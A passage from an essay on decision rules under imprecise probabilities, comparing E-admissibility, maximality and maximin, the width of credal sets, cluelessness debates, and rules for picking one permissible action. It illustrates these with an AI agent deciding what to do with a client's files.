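Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, proposed a rule that lies between the two. As under maximality, an action must do at least as well as each rival under some distribution in the credal set, but the distributions used for different rivals can be at most a distance ε apart. If ε is zero, the same distribution must be used for every rival, which is E-admissibility. If ε is as large as the greatest distance between any two distributions in the credal set, the limit has no effect and the rule is maximality.

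Think of the credal set as a committee whose members are probability distributions. E-admissibility requires a single member who ranks the action first, while maximality requires only that, for each alternative, some member ranks the action at least as high, and this can be a different member each time. The tolerance limits how far apart those members' opinions can be.

Archiving is at least as good as deleting only up to a probability of 0.4, and at least as good as keeping only from 0.6, so its gap is 0.2. If archiving were worth 0.45, the gap would be 0.1. Jansen and colleagues add up the differences in probability over all the states, which doubles both figures. The gap measures the shortfall in probability, whereas the corrections in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* measure it in value.

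Jansen and colleagues keep the same payoffs for *f*, *g* and *h* and add a fourth action, with a payoff of 0.6 in the first state and about 0.31 in the second. The probability of the first state lies between 0.3 and 0.8. Neither *h* nor the fourth action is E-admissible, and maximin ranks them equally because both have a lowest expected value of 0.4. The fourth action passes the new test at a tolerance of 0.2, while *h* fails at 0.3 and passes at 0.6. They suggest that this could be a reason to prefer the fourth action. The test needs only one linear program per action.

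Neither the payoffs nor the credal set determines the tolerance, so the designer has to choose it. With an allowed gap of 0.15 in the probability of the first hypothesis, the agent could use an archive worth 0.45 but not one worth 0.4. With a gap of 0.25, it could use either. Having to make that choice is awkward for anyone who adopted set-valued rules to avoid an arbitrary pessimism weight. The measure is easier to justify as a way of ranking maximal actions, since a ranking needs no cut-off.

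### A credal set with a missing edge

As the example from Schervish and colleagues showed, randomising does not always make the two rules agree when part of the credal set's boundary is missing. The example has three states with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃. The credal set contains the distributions in which *p*₁ is at most one third and *p*₂ is at most twice *p*₁. However, when *p*₁ is 0.2 or less, *p*₂ must be strictly less than twice *p*₁. There are three acts:

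| Act | First state | Second state | Third state | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bet | 1 | 0 | 0 | *p*₁ |
| Third act | −1.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 − 2*p*₁ + *p*₂ |

The third act matches the constant only when *p*₂ is exactly twice *p*₁. Every such distribution in the set has *p*₁ above 0.2, and the bet is worth more than both at those distributions, so the third act is never best. It is still maximal because it ties with the constant at probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, and beats the bet by 0.19 to 0.1 at probabilities of 0.1, 0.19 and 0.71.

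Mixing the constant with the bet does not remove the third act. Any mixture that includes the bet is worth less than 0.2 when *p*₁ is below 0.2, while the third act is worth almost 0.2 close to the missing edge. The constant alone does not remove it either, because of the tie.

At the missing point, with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, all three acts are worth 0.2, so adding this point to the credal set makes the third act E-admissible. Maximality permits the same acts with or without it. Schervish and colleagues count this in favour of E-admissibility, because it can distinguish between credal sets that give the same results in pairwise comparisons.

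Maximality also fails to distinguish some credal sets that differ by more than a missing edge. Seidenfeld and colleagues show how to construct, for any distribution, a menu on which E-admissibility permits every option exactly when the credal set contains that distribution. For even odds between two hypotheses, their method produces the familiar menu of deleting, keeping, and archiving, with archiving worth exactly 0.5. Under E-admissibility, an agent whose credal set contains only the probabilities 0.25 and 0.75 must reject archiving, but an agent whose set also contains everything in between may archive. Maximality permits archiving in both cases.

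### Pure hypotheses and mixtures

An agent that is unsure about values could go further and admit only the *pure* hypotheses, so that each member of its credal set gives one of them probability 1. Suppose the archive is worth 0.6 under both hypotheses. It is then the best action when the first hypothesis has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. But deletion is better if the first hypothesis is certain, and keeping is better if the second is, so E-admissibility with only pure hypotheses forbids the archive. This is hard to accept, because the archive is worth more under both hypotheses than a coin toss between the two permissible actions, which is worth 0.5.

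Maximality returns the same set whether or not the agent admits mixtures of the two hypotheses, because an action with a higher expected value than another under both hypotheses also has a higher expected value under every mixture of them.

Levi required credal sets to be convex, meaning that they contain every mixture of their members. Seidenfeld and colleagues argue against this requirement with a medical example. Two experts assign different probabilities to a patient being allergic and to the day being sunny, but both consider the two events independent. The first puts the probability of an allergy at 0.4 and of sunshine at 0.2, and the second puts them at 0.6 and 0.8. Treatment 1 works only if the patient isn't allergic, and treatment 2 works only if the patient is. The third option is to pay a fee of 0.01, look at the weather, and use treatment 2 if it is sunny and treatment 1 if it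 is not.

| Option | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Weather option | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Both experts reject the weather option, but it is best under the equal mixture. An agent that admits mixtures may therefore pay for information that both experts consider irrelevant. Maximality permits this even without mixtures, because for each treatment, one of the experts considers the weather option better. De Bock and de Cooman studied the general requirement that an agent should never pay to learn about one event when choosing between bets on an independent one. They found that this requirement has very strong consequences, which could support the mixing condition and therefore E-admissibility.

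The example is less damaging to mixtures than it looks. Each expert considers the weather irrelevant to the allergy, but it is relevant to someone who is unsure which expert to trust. Sunshine is four times as likely according to the second expert, so a sunny day is evidence that the second expert is right. For someone who initially trusts both equally, it raises the probability of an allergy from 0.5 to 0.56. Paying a small fee for that evidence is not obviously a mistake.

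A better reason to leave out some mixtures is that a person's choices may exclude them. Suppose the archive is worth 0.6, and the client definitely rejects it when deletion and keeping are also available. The probability of the first hypothesis must then be below 0.4 or above 0.6, but the client has not revealed which, so the interval from 0.25 to 0.75 now has a gap in the middle. If the agent filled the gap with mixtures, it could use the archive that the client had just rejected. Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues (2022) give an algorithm for this kind of evidence in *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices*. Each rejection means that at least one of the remaining options is better. The algorithm goes through every way of selecting one better option for each rejected one, and uses linear programming to check whether any distribution consistent with that selection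 makes the action in question best. A sensible default is to admit all mixtures and then remove the ones that the evidence rules out.

### Comparing units between hypotheses

To average values across two hypotheses, an agent needs an exchange rate between their units. The file example assumed one by making a complete success worth 1 under both. Suppose someone multiplies every value under the second hypothesis by 4, so that keeping the files is worth 4 under it, though nothing about the client has changed. Whether this affects the permissible set depends on which mixtures the agent admits.

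If it admits only pure hypotheses, nothing changes, because the order of the actions under each hypothesis stays the same. If it admits all mixtures, the permissible set also stays the same, for a less obvious reason. Let *u*₁(*a*) and *u*₂(*a*) be the values of action *a* under the two hypotheses, and multiply the second by a positive number *k*. At probability *p*, the new expected value is

*p* *u*₁(*a*) + (1 − *p*) *k* *u*₂(*a*).

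Dividing by *p* + (1 − *p*)*k* does not change the order of the actions, and gives

*q* *u*₁(*a*) + (1 − *q*) *u*₂(*a*), where *q* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*k*).

The new values at probability *p* therefore rank the actions as the old values did at probability *q*. Because *q* goes from 0 to 1 as *p* does, the set of possible rankings is unchanged, so E-admissibility and maximality each permit the same actions as before.

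This argument fails if the agent admits only a restricted range of mixtures. With *k* = 4, the interval from 0.25 to 0.75 corresponds to old probabilities from about 0.08 to 0.43. Deletion was best only at old probabilities of 0.5 or above, so it is no longer E-admissible. With the original archive, worth 0.4 in the old units, both rules now permit only keeping the files. Even at *p* = 0.75, keeping is worth 1, deletion 0.75 and the archive 0.7. The engineer could restore the old answer by changing the interval to between about 0.57 and 0.92. An interval such as "25 to 75 per cent" therefore does not determine which actions are permitted until someone fixes how much a success under one hypothesis is worth compared with a success under the other.

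Maximin depends on the units too. With the interval from 0.25 to 0.75, multiplying the values under the second hypothesis by 4 switches its selection from the archive to keeping the files. Maximin still depends on the units when all mixtures are admitted. Suppose a second archive is worth 0.6 under the first hypothesis and 0.3 under the second. In the original units, maximin selects the first archive because its worst value is 0.4. After the multiplication, the second archive is worth 0.6 and 1.2, so maximin selects it instead. Maximin also depends on the zero point. Adding 1 to every value under the second hypothesis makes deletion worth 1 under both, and maximin then selects deletion. Such a shift never affects E-admissibility or maximality, because under any given distribution it adds the same amount to every action.

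### Combining beliefs with values

Levi wanted a single theory for unsettled beliefs and unsettled values. *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best* (2006) calls it "extremely unrealistic" to suppose that agents assign one real-valued utility to each consequence, and more realistic to suppose that they have a set of permissible utility functions. In *Hard Choices* (1986), Levi argued that people often have to act before they have balanced their competing values, and that a rational act must then be admissible but need not be optimal.

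Levi's *cross product rule* combines the two kinds of uncertainty by pairing every permissible probability distribution with every permissible utility function. An action is E-admissible if it is best for at least one pair. Seidenfeld and colleagues use a more general version, in which the agent may admit some pairs and not others. The two versions coincide when the admitted pairs are all the combinations of a convex set of probabilities and a convex set of utilities.

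The difference matters if particular beliefs go with particular values. Suppose two advisers disagree about the client's files. The first gives an audit a probability of 0.9 and thinks the client only wants the space back. The second gives an audit a probability of 0.1 and thinks the client wants the records. A new option, making certified copies, is worthless to a client who wants space. To a client who wants records, it is worth 1 if there is an audit and 0 if there isn't, while simply keeping the files is worth 0.5 either way. The first adviser would delete the files and the second would keep them. But the cross product rule also pairs the first adviser's probability with the second adviser's values. For that pair, making certified copies has an expected value of 0.9 and is the best action, although neither adviser recommends it.

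Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish raised a general form of this problem in 1989. They proved that if two people differ in both probabilities and utilities, a set of probability-utility pairs that preserves exactly the preferences they share cannot satisfy the cross product rule. Leeds objected in 1990 that the results of Levi's theory depend on how the agent divides up the possible consequences. Levi (1999), in *Value Commitments, Value Conflict, and the Separability of Belief and Value*, replied that the disagreement is about how far beliefs and values can be separated.

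For a single agent, the answer probably depends on where its evidence comes from. If the agent learns about audits from public records and about the client's wishes from the client, any combination of the two could be true, and the agent has good reason to consider certified copies. If it infers both from the client's behaviour, the two are not independent. A client who keeps every document may care about records, or may care only about space but expect an audit. An agent that admitted every combination would also have to consider a client who cares only about space and expects no audit, and that combination would not explain the behaviour.

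## How wide the set of hypotheses should be

In the file example, the probability of the first hypothesis lay between 0.25 and 0.75, and nothing in the story about the client explains those figures. Suppose instead that the interval is 0.5 plus or minus *d*. Deleting the files (*f*) and keeping them (*g*) are each best somewhere in the interval, so both rules permit them whatever *d* is. Maximality also permits the archive (*h*), worth 0.4, if the interval includes both 0.4 and 0.6, which requires *d* to be at least 0.1. Under maximality, an engineer with an interval from 0.41 to 0.59 has to rule the archive out, but one with an interval from 0.39 to 0.61 may use it.

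The pessimism weight *w* produced a threshold of the same kind. Under Hurwicz's rule *f* and *g* both score 0.5 − *d*(2*w* − 1), so the agent takes the archive when *d*(2*w* − 1) is above 0.1. The score of any action is its expected value at the middle of the interval, minus *d*(2*w* − 1) times the gap between its values under the two hypotheses. The width and the weight therefore affect choices only through the product *d*(2*w* − 1). An agent with a weight of 0.7 and an interval from 0.25 to 0.75 makes the same choices from every menu as a maximin agent with an interval from 0.4 to 0.6, so an observer could not tell from their behaviour which was less sure and which was more pessimistic.

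The decision theorist Brian Hill makes a similar complaint about maximin in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (2019). In his example, an urn contains black and white balls in unknown proportion. Ann evaluates bets on black using every probability from 0 to 1, while Bob uses only those from 0.25 to 0.75. Bob may have extra information, or he may mind uncertainty less, and maximin can't represent the difference. The interval a designer reports may therefore reflect partly the evidence and partly the designer's tolerance for uncertainty.

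### What widening does to each rule

Adding distributions to a credal set can lower an action's lowest expected value but never raise it. An action with the same value under every hypothesis keeps that value, so maximin increasingly favours such actions as the set grows. Under E-admissibility and maximality, by contrast, adding distributions can add permissible actions but never remove them. Troffaes points out that these rules return fewer actions as beliefs become more definite, while maximin usually selects a single action even in complete ignorance.

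In the file example, the two effects are similar, because a wider interval leads maximin to choose the archive and maximality to permit it. The effects differ when the action is dangerous. Suppose a risky action yields 1 if a good hypothesis is true and −10 if a bad one is, while a safe action yields 0 either way. If the good hypothesis has probability *p*, the risky action's expected value is 11*p* − 10, which is zero when *p* is 10/11, or about 0.91.

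| Interval for the good hypothesis | Expected value of the risky action | Maximin chooses | E-admissibility and maximality permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 to 0.90 | −3.4 to −0.1 | safe | safe |
| 0.05 to 0.92 | −9.45 to 0.12 | safe | safe and risky |
| 0.92 to 0.99 | 0.12 to 0.89 | risky | risky |

From the first row to the second, the agent's interval of probabilities for the good hypothesis widens at both ends. Nearly all of the added distributions make the risky action look worse than before, yet the rules no longer prohibit it. They permit it as soon as one admitted distribution gives the good hypothesis a probability of at least 10/11, regardless of the others. Hurwicz's rule with the same interval would reject the risky action for any pessimism weight above about 0.013.

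In this problem, only the upper end of the interval matters. A larger possible loss raises the threshold that the upper end must reach for the action to be permitted. If the bad outcome were −1,000, the threshold would be 1,000/1,001, and an agent with an upper limit of 0.95 could not take the action. But an agent whose interval includes certainty in the good hypothesis will permit the action however large the loss is. That is an uncomfortable property in a rule meant for agents that might do serious damage, so the width of the interval is a safety parameter.

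### Cluelessness

Philosophers have debated how much wide sets permit mostly in connection with charity. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) compares a charity that grants wishes to critically ill children, at about $7,500 a wish, with one that distributes bed nets against malaria. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimated that the second charity saves a young child's life for about $4,500. Someone who only wants to do the most good seems required to prefer the nets.

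But saving a life has indirect effects. Studies conflict on whether lower child mortality raises or reduces population, and a larger population could strain the environment or speed up innovation. Either effect might slightly change the risk of human extinction. So much future value could depend on human survival that changing this risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point might outweigh everything else. If the donor's credal set is spread widely enough over these possibilities, the wishes have higher expected value than the nets under some distribution in it. Neither charity then beats the other under every distribution, so both are permissible. Mogensen expects the same result for other leading charities, and doubts that projects aimed directly at the far future would escape it, because there is little evidence that they work.

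With only these two charities to choose from, E-admissibility gives the same answer, but it may be stricter when there are more options. A distribution on which bed nets do harm by raising the population probably favours family planning over wishes by an even larger margin. If some better-targeted alternative of this sort beats the wish charity under each distribution in the set, the wish charity is never best and E-admissibility forbids it. Maximality still permits it unless a single alternative is better under every distribution. Mogensen raises this possibility but doubts that donors can find alternatives with sufficiently reliable effects.

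The argument depends on a wide credal set, and Mogensen admits that nobody can prove a rational donor must have one. There is no accepted theory of how wide a set should be for given evidence, and people can't always tell what their evidence is. The case for a wide set rests largely on intuition. Mogensen also does not endorse maximality. He is inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities, but knows of no decision theory that supports those rankings without understating the uncertainty.

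The debate resumed when the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, held *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), which invited critiques of a series of essays by Anthony DiGiovanni. DiGiovanni argues that people fail to conceive of many consequences of their actions and picture others only coarsely. On this view, precise expected values are unjustified, and imprecise ones leave most large-scale comparisons unsettled. Impartial altruism alone would therefore give no reason to choose one strategy over another.

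The agent with the client's files would have the same trouble if its value hypotheses counted every distant effect of deleting a file. Its designer can avoid most of this trouble by using hypotheses about what the client wants done with the files. This works because the task is narrow, and it would not help an agent instructed to benefit humanity.

### The ends of the interval

Adding mixtures of admitted distributions never changes which actions maximality permits, so with two hypotheses only the ends of the interval of probabilities matter. An agent may think the middle of the interval fits its evidence much better than the extremes, but that opinion doesn't affect which actions are permitted.

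Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, gives cases where this seems wrong. In one, an action's expected value, compared with doing nothing, ranges from a minute loss to a gain of a million. One outlying distribution is enough to prevent maximality from preferring the action. Trivial evidence that moved the lower end from just below zero to just above it would produce a strict preference, while doubling the upper end would change nothing. Defenders of imprecise probabilities generally accept that the ends are vague, so the verdict may depend on an arbitrary decision about whether to include a single distribution.

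The same fault affects the risky action. With an interval from 0.05 to 0.92, it is permitted even though it is the better choice in only about the top 1 per cent of the interval's length. A designer could ignore a small margin at each end, but this only narrows the interval, and the designer would have to decide how much to trim.

A commenter on the essay replied that the rule discards no information about likelihood, because the set contains none. On this view, each distribution is one admissible way to make incomplete evidence precise. If one distribution were less plausible than another, it should not be in the set at all, and a large part of the set does not meaningfully outweigh a small part. Vinding answers that people can tell plausible distributions from implausible ones, and that it would be surprising if they could not make finer distinctions.

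*Maximality seems asymmetrical and losing information?*, another forum exchange, concerns a forecast that gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance of heavy rain. One participant would weigh the two figures equally and use 25 per cent. The second replies that a forecaster may have reasons for a high figure and reasons for a low one without being able to say which are stronger, and that reducing the range to one number loses this information. The second participant accepts equal weighting for coins whose biases lie somewhere between 20 and 70 per cent, because the range provides a natural scale there, which guesses about the far future lack.

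The alternatives have costs too. Vinding suggests, as one simple option, comparing the midpoints of the actions' ranges of expected value. This is Hurwicz's rule with a pessimism weight of 0.5, so it brings the weight back. A judge of the forum's essay competition objected that the ranking can reverse when the same background consequences accompany both actions. Vinding supplied an example, with expected values under four distributions:

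| Prospect | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 to 0 | −1 |
| A with background | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 to 0 | −1 |
| B with background | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |

The background is worth −1, −1, 1 and 1 under the four distributions, whichever action the agent takes. A's range has the higher minimum and maximum without the background, but B's has both when the background is included. The ranking therefore reverses at the midpoint and at every other pessimism weight. Maximality permits both actions in either case, because the background doesn't change the differences between them. Vinding is willing to accept the reversal, arguing that the comparison should depend on expectations about the total outcome.

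According to *Results cluelessness critiques competition* (2026), the essay shared second place among 76 entries, but the judges, Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, had not significantly changed their minds. The commenter seems right about a bare credal set, because the rule has no likelihoods to use if the agent supplies only a list of admissible distributions. Real agents often know more, and those that do should record which distributions are better supported. Any method that picks an action by its degree of support will need the same record.

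### Sets that are too narrow

Shrinking the interval reduces excessive permissiveness, but it can also rule out actions that should be permitted. In the last row of the risky-action table, an agent with an interval from 0.92 to 0.99 must take the risky action, because the safe one has a lower expected value under every distribution in the interval. If the evidence supports a probability of 0.8, the risky action has an expected value of −1.2, yet the agent still may not take the safe one. Extending the interval down to 0.8 would permit the safe action again, but it would not forbid the risky one.

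A missing hypothesis is worse, because widening the interval between the other hypotheses cannot add it. The robot whose designer never thought of lava had this problem. Suppose the client's files might be under a court order, in which case deleting them is worth −10 and keeping them 1. An agent with only the original two hypotheses cannot take the order into account.

Adding the third hypothesis does not by itself make deletion impermissible either. The set still contains the old distributions, which give the court order no probability, and deletion is best under some of them. The designer also has to remove those distributions, for example by requiring every distribution to give the order a probability of at least 0.1. Deletion is then worth at most 0.9 − 1, or −0.1, and keeping is always worth more. Under these rules, listing a danger as a hypothesis does not rule out any action unless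 the designer also sets a minimum probability for it.

People who report intervals also have to balance the two errors. *Confidence in Belief, Weight of Evidence and Uncertainty Reporting* (Hill, 2019) describes this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness, since widening an interval makes it more likely to be right but less useful. The right balance depends partly on a value judgement about whether it is worse to be wrong or to be vague. For an AI agent, the answer can differ from action to action. The designer may want a low lower limit, so that the agent is allowed to act cautiously, and a firm upper limit to prevent it from gambling.

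### Cut-offs based on evidence

Keeping every distribution that is consistent with the evidence would be the least arbitrary method, but Hill explains that it fails because evidence strictly excludes so few distributions. After a million draws from an urn, half of them black, the evidence strictly excludes only 0 and 1 as the probability of black, since any other value could have produced that record, however improbably.

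Under a related proposal from Roger White, an agent's probabilities should cover every objective chance that the evidence leaves open. Mogensen reports a counterexample by James Joyce in which someone draws a coin at random from an urn. For every coin biased towards heads, the urn contains another equally biased towards tails. The drawn coin's chance of landing heads could be almost anything, but the right probability for heads on the next toss is exactly one half.

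The agent therefore needs a rule for excluding hypotheses that the evidence makes implausible but does not rule out. A *likelihood cut-off* keeps a hypothesis if the probability it gives to the evidence is at least some fraction of the probability the best candidate gives. Suppose the agent knows that half of *n* earlier clients wanted the space and half wanted the records, and that the present client is typical of them. If *p* is the probability that a client wants the space, the relative likelihood of *p* is (4*p*(1 − *p*)) to the power *n*/2.

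| Earlier clients | Interval at a cut-off of 0.15 | Interval at a cut-off of 0.10 | Maximality permits the archive if the cut-off is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 to 0.78 | 0.20 to 0.80 | about 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.404 to 0.596 | 0.394 to 0.606 | about 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.469 to 0.531 | 0.466 to 0.534 | about 1 in 700 million |

With 100 clients, a designer who uses a cut-off of 0.15 forbids the archive and one who uses 0.10 permits it, and nothing in the record supports one cut-off over the other. With ten clients or a thousand, the verdict is the same for any cut-off a designer is likely to consider. The choice of cut-off is still arbitrary, but enough data can keep it from affecting the verdict.

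A *posterior cut-off* starts with a probability distribution over the possible values of *p*, updates it on the record, and keeps a central interval that holds, say, 95 per cent of the updated probability. With a uniform starting distribution and a record of 100 clients split evenly, the interval runs from about 0.404 to 0.596. At 99 per cent it runs from about 0.374 to 0.626, and the archive becomes permissible. This method requires a choice of starting distribution as well as a percentage. An agent with a distribution over *p* could also average it into a single probability and maximise expected value, and so would not need a set of hypotheses. Conformal prediction, which calibrates sets of possible answers on past cases, also requires a threshold.

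### Letting the width depend on the stakes

A fixed cut-off uses the same interval whatever the stakes. In *Confidence and decision*, Hill (2013) proposed that larger stakes should require more confidence in a probability judgement before it may influence the choice. Suppose an urn of 100 balls contains at least ten black ones, and one of two observed draws was black. Someone might pay no more than $1 million for a bet that pays $10 million on black, but much more than ten cents for one that pays $1. An agent with a fixed credal set has to offer the same proportion of the prize in both cases, but offering different proportions isn't obviously irrational.

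Hill replaces the single credal set with a family of sets, each inside the next. The smallest contains only the distributions the agent finds most credible. The agent is more confident in a judgement that holds throughout a larger set. The *cautiousness coefficient* assigns a set from the family to each decision, with larger sets for higher stakes. In 1982, Gärdenfors and Sahlin had suggested a numerical measure of how reliable each distribution is, and Hill keeps only the ordering.

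This separates evidence from a person's taste for caution. If Ann and Bob have the same family of sets but use different sets from it for the same bet, they agree about the evidence and differ in caution. In public decisions, Hill would have experts supply the family and policy makers the cautiousness coefficient. A designer could divide the work on an AI agent in the same way.

Some institutions already report both quantities. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill 2025) cites the UN climate panel's estimates of how far a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet. The panel considers warming between 2.5 and 4 degrees likely, with high confidence, and warming below 5 degrees very likely, with medium confidence.

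Different experts may mean different things by "high confidence", so Hill suggests a common scale based on urns. Each urn contains 20 balls, and exactly half of the draws observed from it were red. The expert considers the claim that the next ball has at least a 0.4 probability of being red, and says how many draws it would take to be as confident in that claim as in the judgement under discussion. More draws mean higher confidence. This makes confidence comparable between people, but it leaves open how much confidence a given decision needs.

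Under set-valued rules, the proposal has the awkward consequence that higher stakes can make a risky action permissible. Hill's principle is to choose boldly with sufficient confidence and cautiously without it, and the maximin version of the theory does this. But suppose that an agent with a set-valued rule uses the interval from 0.60 to 0.90 for small decisions and the interval from 0.05 to 0.92 for large ones. The risky action is then forbidden when the payoffs are in cents but permissible when they are in millions. Hill also discusses a version with maximality, but an AI agent using it would need an additional instruction to favour safety when both actions are permissible.

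### Learning from data

An agent can also let its interval narrow as evidence comes in, by applying Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set. Suppose a message from the client is nine times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second. Each distribution's odds on the first hypothesis rise ninefold. An interval from 0.25 to 0.75 becomes one from 0.75 to about 0.96, so its width falls from 0.5 to 0.21. An interval from 0.01 to 0.99 becomes one from about 0.08 to 0.999, which is still 0.92 wide. If the agent began with every probability between 0 and 1, the interval would not narrow at all, because each probability in that range is the updated value of some starting probability.

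Starting with complete openness therefore prevents learning, so the designer has to exclude some distributions before seeing any data. Hill (2019), in *Updating Confidence in Beliefs*, gives a rule for updating nested sets that can start from complete ignorance. But Hill also recognises a separate "caution in learning", an agent's reluctance to draw strong conclusions from limited data. Someone has to choose this attitude too, separately from the agent's caution in decisions.

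Evidence is more useful for choosing the width than for choosing the pessimism weight. An interval for the share of clients who want their space back can be wrong, and the agent's designer can check how often such intervals contained the true share in the past. A pessimism weight of 0.7 can't be checked this way, because it doesn't estimate any fact. In practice this advantage is smaller, because abundant data also makes the weight unimportant. With 1,000 earlier clients and a cut-off of 0.15, *d* is about 0.03, and no pessimism weight could lead the agent to choose the archive.

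Choosing the width is harder when the hypotheses predict the same data, as the robot's rival reward functions do on a map without lava. The interval then keeps the width the designer gave it, and the evidence supports that width no better than it would support a pessimism weight.

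## How one action is picked from the permissible set

When the probability of the first hypothesis can be anything from 0.25 to 0.75, both rules permit the agent to delete the client's files (*f*) or keep them (*g*), and maximality also permits the slow archive (*h*). The agent can take only one of these actions, so it needs a second rule, called a *selection rule*, to pick one from the permissible set. The choice of selection rule matters because the permissible actions usually aren't equally good.

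### Why permissible actions are not tied

Two actions are *incomparable* (many philosophers say "incommensurable") if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. The usual way to distinguish this from equality is the small-improvement test. When neither of two actions is better, we improve one slightly. If they were equally good, the improved one must now be better than the other, so if it isn't, they were incomparable.

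Suppose that deleting the files also saves some electricity, which adds 0.01 to the value of deletion under both hypotheses. Deletion is now worth *p* + 0.01, and keeping is still worth 1 − *p*. Keeping is best when *p* is at most 0.495, instead of 0.5, so both rules still permit it. The saving would have to exceed 0.5 to make deletion better across the whole interval. But if the agent can delete either with or without the saving, a saving of 0.01 is enough to rule out deleting without it.

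An agent that mistook the permissible set for a tie would decide by the electricity alone and, for a gain of a hundredth, destroy records the client may need. Hurwicz's rule has this fault because it gives *f* and *g* the same score at every pessimism weight, so after the improvement it ranks deletion above keeping at every weight.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* finds a hint of the test in Savage's work of 1954, and reports that Luce presented a version in 1958 and attributed it to Howard Raiffa. In Joseph Raz's well-known example, neither a career as a lawyer nor one as a clarinettist seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one. Some philosophers think one career is better but nobody can tell which. Others, such as John Broome, blame the vagueness of the word "better", and *The small improvement argument*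 (2008) contends that the test cannot distinguish incomparability from this vagueness. Ruth Chang holds that the careers stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par".

The test has a similar limit for the agent. The client may have a definite wish that the agent doesn't know, in which case one action is better and the agent may pick the wrong one. Or the client may be torn, with no definite wish for the agent to discover. The same credal set can represent both situations, and the test gives the same result in both.

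Philosophers also disagree about whether a choice between incomparable options can be justified. Amartya Sen holds that a choice is justified if no alternative is better, which is the idea behind maximality. Chang requires some positive relation between the options, such as being on a par, and thinks no choice between truly incomparable options is objectively rational. Sen's standard seems more useful for an agent that has to act, but it doesn't identify which permissible action to take.

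### Five selection rules

The table shows five selection rules applied to the client's files. We assume that the proxy (the score the developers trained the agent on) matches the first hypothesis, and that the agent habitually takes the first permissible action on its list.

| Selection rule | Pick from *f* and *g* | Pick from *f*, *g* and *h* | Judgement involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | either, with equal chances | any, with equal chances | what counts as one action |
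| Best worst case | *f* or *g*, tied | *h* | how much the worst case matters |
| Largest share of the credal set | *f* or *g*, tied | *f* or *g*, tied | how to measure the set |
| Highest proxy score | *f* | *f* | whether to trust the proxy in cases of doubt |
| Fixed habit | *f* | *f* | the order of the list |

### Random choice

A fair draw between *f* and *g* has an expected value of 0.5 whatever *p* is. Adding the archive to the draw lowers the expected value to 1.4/3, or about 0.47. Under every distribution in the set, drawing from all the actions that maximality permits is therefore worse than drawing from only the E-admissible ones.

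In a random draw, the odds depend on how the designer lists the actions. If "delete now" and "delete tonight" are separate entries, the chance of deletion rises from a half to two thirds, although the client's situation is the same. The size of the possible losses has no effect on the odds. The risky action discussed earlier yields 1 under a good hypothesis and −10 under a bad one. If the probability of the good hypothesis could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.92, both rules permit that action alongside a safe one worth 0. Tossing a coin between them has an expected value between −4.7 and 0.06.

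Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, finds a random pick appropriate for choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but it seems out of place for Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and caring for his mother. Wang is also concerned about accountability, because randomising breaks the causal link between an agent's internal states and what it does.

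Caspar Hare devised a puzzle about such draws that compares two gambles on a coin toss. In the first, the agent deletes on heads and keeps on tails, and either result is improved by 0.01. In the second, the agent keeps on heads and deletes on tails, with no improvement. Whichever way the coin lands, the two gambles' results are incomparable, so comparing them gives no reason to prefer the first gamble. Hare thinks the agent should prefer it anyway. E-admissibility and maximality both permit only the first gamble, because it is worth 0.51 and the second 0.5 under every distribution.

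### The best worst case

Levi suggested picking the E-admissible action whose lowest expected value is highest. He called such actions *S-admissible*, where S stands for security. Among the six bets on a coin, this rule picks bet 3, which is worth at least 2.28, whereas maximin over all six picks bet 5, which is worth 2.35 but is never best. For the client's files, *f* and *g* tie because both have a lowest expected value of 0.25. The archive guarantees 0.4, but E-admissibility has already excluded it.

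Using the two stages together can violate Sen's property α, which requires that an action permissible in a menu stay permissible when other actions are removed. Suppose that keeping the files becomes impossible. The archive is now best when *p* is below 0.4, so it becomes E-admissible, and its guaranteed 0.4 is higher than deletion's 0.25. An agent that could choose deletion when keeping was also available must now use the archive. Levi accepted the violation because the agent has no overall ranking for its choices to reveal.

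Levi also insisted that the second stage is "not a counsel of pessimism". By that point, the agent's beliefs can't narrow the choice any further. The agent considers the worst case because it values security, not because it expects the worst to happen. Levi allowed agents to use other criteria instead. "Security" can mean either the lowest expected value or the worst possible outcome.

This defence is weaker when maximality is the first stage. An action selected by maximin (a pessimism weight of 1) from the whole menu is always maximal, so, as Levi points out, applying maximin to the maximal actions is equivalent to applying it to all actions. In the file example, both procedures select the archive. The same equivalence holds for any other pessimism weight if the credal set is closed. E-admissibility at least limits the second stage to actions that are best under some distribution.

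### The share of the credal set

Another selection rule picks the action that is best under the largest part of the credal set. Keeping is best from 0.25 to 0.5 and deletion from 0.5 to 0.75, so they tie. Jansen and colleagues use the same payoffs with an interval from 0.3 to 0.8, where deletion is best over a length of 0.3 and keeping over 0.2. They suggest this could be a reason to prefer deletion.

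With three or more hypotheses, the region where an action is best has a shape as well as a size. Jansen and colleagues propose two measures of what they call the *extent* of E-admissibility:

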